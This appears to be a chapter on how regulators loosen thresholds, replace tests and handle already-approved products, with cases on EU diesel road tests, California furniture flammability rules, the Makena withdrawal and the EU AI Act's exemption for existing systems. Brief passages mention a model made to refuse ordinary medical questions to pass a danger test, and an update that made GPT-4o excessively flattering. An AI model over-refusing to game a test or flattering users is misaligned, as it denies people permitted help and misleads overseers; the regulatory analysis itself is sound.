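American courts generally require agencies to justify loosening a rule as carefully as making one. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The government had decided the automatic belts would do little good, but had not considered requiring airbags alone.

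Some statutes put extra limits on loosening a threshold. Since 1996, any drinking-water standard the EPA revises must protect health at least as well as the old one. Under the Clean Air Act, if the agency relaxes an air-quality limit, areas that had not yet met the old limit must keep controls at least as strict as before.

There are two good arguments for treating loosening a threshold differently from tightening it. First, a false pass often does more harm than a false fail, so mistakenly loosening a threshold is often worse than mistakenly tightening it. Second, the companies that would benefit from a looser threshold know who they are and can hire lobbyists, while the people it would injure usually don't yet know they will be injured.

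But if thresholds could only get stricter, regulators would hesitate to set cautious provisional ones, and companies would fight every provisional number as if it were permanent. A threshold that is too strict can also lead to deaths by keeping a useful medicine from patients.

Even if tightening and loosening a threshold require the same standard of proof, loosening is much harder when the tolerable risk is low. Suppose the chatbot regulator requires a score of 93 percent on its dosing test, and developers ask to lower this to 90. Under its cost rule, the regulator may accept chatbots that score between 90 and 93 only if fewer than 1 percent of them are dangerous. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the developers would need to examine 299 such chatbots without finding a dangerous one.

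If the threshold is already 90 and patients' groups want to raise it to 93, they can meet the same standard of proof by examining 20 chatbots from the same range and finding two dangerous ones. If only 1 percent of such chatbots were dangerous, a sample of 20 would include two or more dangerous ones only 1.7 percent of the time. The case for loosening requires about 15 times as many chatbots, even though the regulator holds both sides to the same standard.

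For rare and serious dangers, a law needs to ensure that nobody loosens a threshold without meeting the ordinary burden of proof. It probably doesn't need to set a formally higher burden for loosening. Meeting the ordinary burden should require evidence about the systems that the change would newly let through. A complaint that the rule is expensive can help the regulator weigh the costs, but it isn't evidence of how many of those systems are dangerous. Provisional thresholds should be an exception. If a regulator announced a number as a guess, it should be able to correct it in either direction using whatever better evidence it has by the review date.

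There may never be 299 AI models just below a capability threshold, or just above a compute threshold, to examine. A regulator that insisted on this kind of proof could never relax a rule for the most advanced models, even if the rule were plainly too strict. A regulator can instead exempt models one at a time, through the kind of rebuttal rule suggested earlier for Europe's compute threshold. If nearly every model in some range of compute earned an exemption, the regulator would also have much better evidence for moving the threshold.

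## Replacing a test and dealing with systems already approved

A regulator can grant exemptions one at a time to relax a rule without disturbing anyone who already complies. Replacing a test is more disruptive because products that passed the old test are already on sale and people depend on them, but some of these products would fail the new test.

### From diagnosis to transition

A regulator can replace a test in six steps:

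1. Diagnose the failure, to find out whether the test needs new content or only a new threshold.
2. Give the old test and the new one to the same systems.
3. Estimate how many results would change, in both directions.
4. Set the threshold for the new test.
5. Choose a transition, with one date for new applicants and another for products already on sale.
6. Decide what a pass on the old test is still worth.

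Suppose a regulator has approved 100 medical chatbots using a test of single questions. Many of the chatbots now hold long conversations and order medicines, so the regulator introduces a new test that puts each one through several hundred simulated consultations. Twelve of the 100 fail it.

Testing a random sample of 25 would have been cheaper. But if three had failed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would have run from about 3 to 31 percent, and the regulator would not have known where between three and thirty the number of disrupted companies would fall.

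The regulator should also give the new test to chatbots that failed the old one. Testing only approved chatbots cannot show whether the old test was too strict, because they can only keep or lose their pass. If 8 of 20 rejected chatbots pass the new test and 12 approved ones fail it, the market could gain eight products and lose twelve.

Changing a test is a separate decision from changing how strict it is, but a regulator can easily change the strictness by accident. It can guard against this by publishing how many of the 120 chatbots would pass at several possible thresholds. It should then choose a threshold according to the risk it tolerates, without seeing which company's product has which score. Otherwise companies will press it to set the threshold just below their own scores.

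### Three policies for twelve chatbots

Suppose that 10 of the 100 approved chatbots are dangerous, and that each of these causes four serious injuries a year. The new test fails nine of them and, by mistake, three of the 90 safe ones. The regulator doesn't know which three. The table compares three policies over three years, assuming that developers repair or lose their dangerous chatbots exactly at the deadline:

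| Policy | Injuries caused by the nine | Safe chatbots that leave the market |
|---|---|---|
| Leave all 12 approved | 108 | None |
| Retest within a year and withdraw those that fail again | 36 | Up to three, after a year |
| Withdraw all 12 at once | 0 | Three, immediately |

The tenth dangerous chatbot passes both tests and injures 12 people under every policy.

Immediate withdrawal is clearly best only if it doesn't harm patients. Some may have nobody else to ask, and may ignore symptoms that a chatbot would have recognised. If losing the 12 chatbots causes more than 36 injuries in the first year (three per chatbot), the one-year deadline is safer.

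The regulator can also treat the 12 chatbots differently from one another. Suppose two of the dangerous ones fail badly and cause 10 injuries a year each, while the other seven cause 16 between them. Suspending those two immediately and giving the other ten chatbots a one-year grace period reduces injuries that year from 36 to 16 and keeps most of the service running. This is probably the best policy whenever the new test shows how badly each system failed.

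Old certificates remain in circulation during any transition. Each certificate should state the test version and the date the system passed, so that a hospital buying a chatbot, for example, knows what its certificate means.

### Diesel cars on the road

Carmakers in the European Union used to prove that a car model met the limit on nitrogen oxides by running a car on rollers in a laboratory. The test cycle lasted about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 kilometres an hour. An engine tuned for those conditions could pass and still pollute heavily on a motorway.

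Between 2000 and 2014, the limit for diesel cars fell from 500 milligrams per kilometre to 80. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that emissions on the road fell by only about 40 percent. In its 2014 analysis of road tests, 15 modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the new limit. Volkswagen had used software to cheat, but cars from many other manufacturers also emitted far more on the road than the limit allowed.

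The European Commission added a road test, in which a car carries a portable instrument through town, along country roads and on a motorway. To pass, the car had to stay below the legal limit multiplied by a *conformity factor*:

| Conformity factor | Emissions allowed on the road | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | New models from September 2017, all new cars from September 2019 |
| 1.5, reduced to 1.43 before it took effect | 120 mg/km, then 114 | New models from January 2020, all new cars from January 2021 |
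| 1.1 | 88 mg/km | Later models, under a 2023 amendment |

Of the 88 milligrams that the first factor allowed above the limit, 40 covered the error of the portable instruments and 48 gave carmakers time to adapt. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* reports that the Commission gave manufacturers this extra time after the industry lobbied for it.

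Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for them. It found that the Commission had no power to weaken the limit, according to GreenFleet's *European Commission ordered to reverse RDE emissions-weakening rule*. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, argues in *Cities win challenge to protect people’s health* (2018) that the factors undermined a test meant to fix the diesel scandal. The Brussels Times' *European court backs Brussels over diesel emission limits* notes that even the later allowance of 120 milligrams was well above the 80 set in 2007.

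Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and the factors stayed in force in the meantime. In January 2022, the Court of Justice overturned the ruling. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that the cities had no right to sue because the regulation did not directly affect their legal powers. EU rules on which cars manufacturers may sell do not stop a city from restricting traffic to reduce pollution. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the Commission could lawfully raise the limit.

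The factors loosened the standard compared with the limit in the law, because the cap of 168 milligrams per kilometre was more than double that limit. But a car that emitted seven times the limit, or 560 milligrams, still had to cut its emissions by 70 percent to meet the cap. The Commission could have avoided much of the dispute by stating the allowance for instrument error separately from the extra time, and by asking Parliament and the national governments, which had set the limit, to approve the extra time.

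The new test did not apply to cars already on the road, and their owners bore some of the consequences. Hamburg, for example, closed sections of two streets to older diesels in 2018. Those cars had a valid approval when drivers bought them, and the drivers had no way to check the emissions themselves.

### California's sofas

The European laboratory test let dirty cars pass, whereas California's furniture test led manufacturers to add harmful chemicals to their products. From 1975, a state rule called Technical Bulletin 117 required the foam inside furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants, often several percent of the foam's weight. Many sold the same furniture nationwide to avoid making a separate line for California. Heather Stapleton and colleagues tested foam from 102 American sofas bought between 1985 and 2010 and found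 flame retardants in 85 percent of them.

The chemicals gave little protection in practice. The test applied a flame to bare foam, but in a real sofa the fabric catches fire first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission burned full-size chairs and reported in 2012 that treated foam was not significantly safer in any practical sense than untreated foam. The open-flame test also didn't cover fires started by smouldering cigarettes, the leading cause of deaths in furniture fires.

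Chemical companies cited a 1988 government study in which flame retardants gave people 15 times as long to escape. Its lead author, Vytenis Babrauskas, objected that the products tested contained much more flame retardant than ordinary furniture. The study showed that a large amount of flame retardant can slow a fire, but that is not evidence that the amount in a typical sofa does.

Meanwhile, the chemicals escaped from the foam into house dust, which people, especially small children, swallow. Ami Zota and colleagues reported in 2008 that Californians had about twice as much of one common group of flame retardants in their blood as other Americans. Several studies have linked exposure to these chemicals before birth with lower intelligence scores in childhood. The studies were observational, so they cannot prove the chemicals were the cause.

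In 2013, California replaced the open-flame test with one that places a lit cigarette on a small model of a seat. Manufacturers could use the new test from January 2014 and had to use it from January 2015. They can usually pass without flame retardants by choosing a suitable fabric or adding a barrier layer. The new test still allowed the chemicals, but a separate California law has prohibited most of them in new furniture since 2020.

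Chemical manufacturers argued that the change would leave people unprotected against candles, matches and lighters. One of them, Chemtura, sued in 2014, claiming that state law required an open-flame test, but it lost. The safety objection has some merit, because a cigarette test doesn't measure how furniture resists open flames. Some fire-safety experts also wanted a test that would set fire to a whole piece of furniture. But keeping the old test would not have met the need for open-flame protection, since it had shown so little benefit in real furniture. In 2020, Congress made California's new test the national standard.

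Before adopting a test, a regulator should work out the easiest way to pass it and ask what harm that could do. For example, a developer might pass a test for dangerous biology answers by making its model refuse ordinary medical questions. Testing the model on harmless questions as well would reveal this.

The old sofas stayed in people's homes, and a sofa can last for decades. Recalling them would have been very expensive, so leaving them in use was defensible, but exposure would fall only as people replaced their furniture.

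### Four years to withdraw Makena

In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The approval relied on a trial of 463 women in which the drug reduced births before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier. The FDA considered the reduction in early births reasonably likely to predict healthier babies, so it granted *accelerated approval* on condition that the company run a second trial to check.

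The results of the second trial came out in 2019, three years after the trial was due to finish. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, gives the results for its 1,708 women:

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Serious illness or death of the baby | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Unlike the heart drugs in CAST, Makena did not improve even the surrogate in its second trial, so researchers could not reproduce the benefit that had justified its approval. The FDA nevertheless took 49 months from the first announcement of these results to withdraw the drug:

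| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March to October 2019 | 8 | The FDA consulted its outside advisers, who voted 9–7 for withdrawal |
| To October 2020 | 11 | The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal |
| To August 2021 | 10 | The company submitted its evidence, and the FDA agreed to hold a hearing |
| To October 2022 | 14 | The two sides prepared for the hearing and disputed documents and procedure |
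| To April 2023 | 6 | The FDA held the hearing, took written arguments and reached a decision |

The hearing took three days. Witten (2023) explains in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* that the company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its data, though it received an extension. She mentions no comparable deadline for the FDA to hold the hearing or decide.

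Covis and the FDA's drug centre also disagreed about the science. Covis, which had bought the company that sold the drug, argued that women in the second trial were at lower risk than those in the first, and that most lived outside the United States. It pointed to a group of 87 higher-risk women who seemed to benefit, and proposed limiting the drug to women like them while it ran another trial. The centre replied that Covis had chosen its analyses after seeing the results. When the centre applied one of those analyses to the first trial, it did not find the same pattern.

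The advisers voted 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed that Makena benefits babies, and 14–1 against leaving it on the market during another trial. Some said that nobody had shown the drug to work, but that the evidence didn't prove it useless either. That distinction mattered less once the advisers considered the drug's known risks, which include blood clots.

Covis also argued that a new trial would be easier to run if the drug stayed on sale. The patients' representative on the panel disagreed, because a woman who might be assigned a placebo could get the drug elsewhere. This problem can arise whenever a regulator leaves a product on the market while waiting for proof that it works.

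The delay was so long mainly because Makena stayed approved throughout the dispute. Each extra month brought the company more sales, while the FDA had to complete every step of the process before it could act. Fortune (2023) reports that the FDA had never before forced a company to remove a drug approved on early data, since other manufacturers had withdrawn theirs voluntarily.

In March 2023, Covis offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily and asked for time to wind down sales. The drug centre preferred a formal order, because Covis had proposed to withdraw only "at some point in the future", according to Pink Sheet's *Makena*. An order would also remove the generic versions at the same time. The withdrawal notice lists eight of them (FDA, 2023).

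According to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023), Covis wanted patients to be able to finish a 21-week course. The FDA refused and withdrew approval immediately, on 6 April. But FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* acknowledges that doctors might still use stock that had already reached clinics and pharmacies.

Congress had changed the procedure in December 2022, too late for this case. Craven reports that the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and that companies must report progress every six months. The law also streamlines withdrawal, though Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar whom Craven quotes, thinks the process is still lengthy.

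If the provisional approval had an expiry date, a company that finished its trial late would lose sales. The regulator would need the power to grant one short extension, because a trial can be late for legitimate reasons, and patients could otherwise lose a drug that works.

### Europe's exemption for existing AI systems

The AI Act exempts most high-risk AI systems already on sale, such as software that screens job applicants, which is the first policy in the chatbot example. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

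The exemption applies to a type and model, not to individual copies. So a company that sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 could sell new copies in 2035 without ever putting the tool through the Act's conformity assessment, as long as its design had not changed significantly.

The amendments also gave companies longer to qualify for the exemption. The European Union's *Article 111, EU AI Act* (2024) originally exempted only systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The new cutoff is 16 months later for listed uses and 24 months later for AI in products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note, warns companies considering an early launch that a significant design change would end the exemption.

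In the original Act, the European Union (2024) justifies the exemption by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who use the systems. These reasons justify a long deadline, but not an exemption without an end date. The EU set deadlines in similar cases. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and general-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027. The EU gave existing generators of text and images only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as artificial.

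An exemption that ends when the design changes also discourages improvement. Suppose a company discovers that its recruitment tool ranks women unfairly, and that fixing this would require a new design. Under this Act, fixing the tool would subject it to the full rules, while leaving the fault in place would not. American air-pollution law created a similar incentive by exempting existing power plants from the standards for new plants until their owners modified them, and some owners kept old plants running for decades.

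It is also unclear which changes count as "significant". The Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which it defines partly by what the developer planned in its initial conformity assessment. An exempt system never had that assessment, so there is no record to compare the change with. Extending the 2030 deadline to all high-risk systems would solve both problems. Until then, the developer could make urgent safety repairs without losing the exemption.

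### Models that change under the same name

A developer can quickly change an AI model after it passes a test, without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o under the same name, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A pass should therefore apply to one version of a system, including the model's weights, its standing instructions and the tools it can use.

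Repeating a full evaluation after every update would be too expensive, so a regulator might require it only after a significant change. But several small changes can together push a system past the limit. Suppose a medical chatbot is allowed to miss at most 1 percent of emergencies, and it misses 0.5 percent when it passes. If each monthly update adds 0.1 percentage points, it will miss 1.1 percent after six updates.

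Developers should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed the full test. This also makes a gradual rise in the failure rate easier to detect, because small increases add up. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, a developer would need about 86,000 simulated emergencies per version. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1.1 percent would require only about 3,500 per version.

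Developers should also keep a working copy of every version that passed. If an update turns out to be dangerous, they can restore the earlier version instead of shutting down the service. When the regulator replaces the test, it can also run the new test on the saved copies to see whether they pass.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it privately. If the model later fails a new test, the regulator can order the developer to remove the official download, but this does not affect the copies people already have. The regulator can therefore enforce a retest deadline or an immediate withdrawal only against people and companies it can reach, such as cloud providers that host the model or hospitals that use it.

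The first decision therefore needs a stricter threshold. Under the cost rule described earlier, a regulator that considers a false pass 99 times as bad as a false fail can accept up to a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose the regulator chose that ratio assuming it could withdraw the model after six months. If the weights are published and people use them for five years, a false pass could do ten times the harm, and the acceptable chance falls to about 0.1 percent (1 / 991).

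Publishing weights also has benefits, so a false fail does more harm and the limit should be somewhat less strict. One benefit is that independent researchers can run a replacement test on a published model years later without asking the developer, whereas a company may retire a hosted model before anyone learns that the old test missed something.

The original test should also cover changes users could make to the weights, since a little further training can remove a model's safety training. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers, watch for problems, and publish the weights some months later. This would not reveal every danger, but the developer could still withdraw the model before publishing the weights.

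### Fairness to those who complied

A developer that honestly passed the old, flawed test did what the regulator asked, so it should not be fined for relying on the result. It also deserves to see the new requirements early and have a reasonable time to meet them. Its claim to keep selling a dangerous product is much weaker, because the people the product injures also did nothing wrong and had even less influence over the test.

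What the developer knew also matters. The FDA approved Makena on the explicit condition that a second trial check its benefit, so the drug's owners had little reason to expect to keep the approval if the trial failed. Volkswagen cheated on its test, so it could not claim to have relied on the result in good faith. A company that uses Europe's exemption for high-risk AI may never have passed a comparable test. It relied on the absence of a rule, which is a reason to give it time to comply but not to exempt it indefinitely.

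Permanent exemptions are also unfair to competitors. If a new company has to pay for a conformity assessment and an older rival selling a similar tool does not, the rival gains an advantage just for arriving first. Buyers can lose too, as the owners of Hamburg's older diesels did. A regulator that withdraws a product because its own test was wrong could reasonably require the manufacturer to offer refunds, and could itself pay part of the cost if the manufacturer acted in good faith.

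Most of these disputes are easier to settle before anyone has a product to defend. An approval could state that it lasts three years and that the regulator may replace the test with twelve months' notice or suspend a product immediately on evidence of serious harm. A developer that accepted those terms could plan for a retest from the start.
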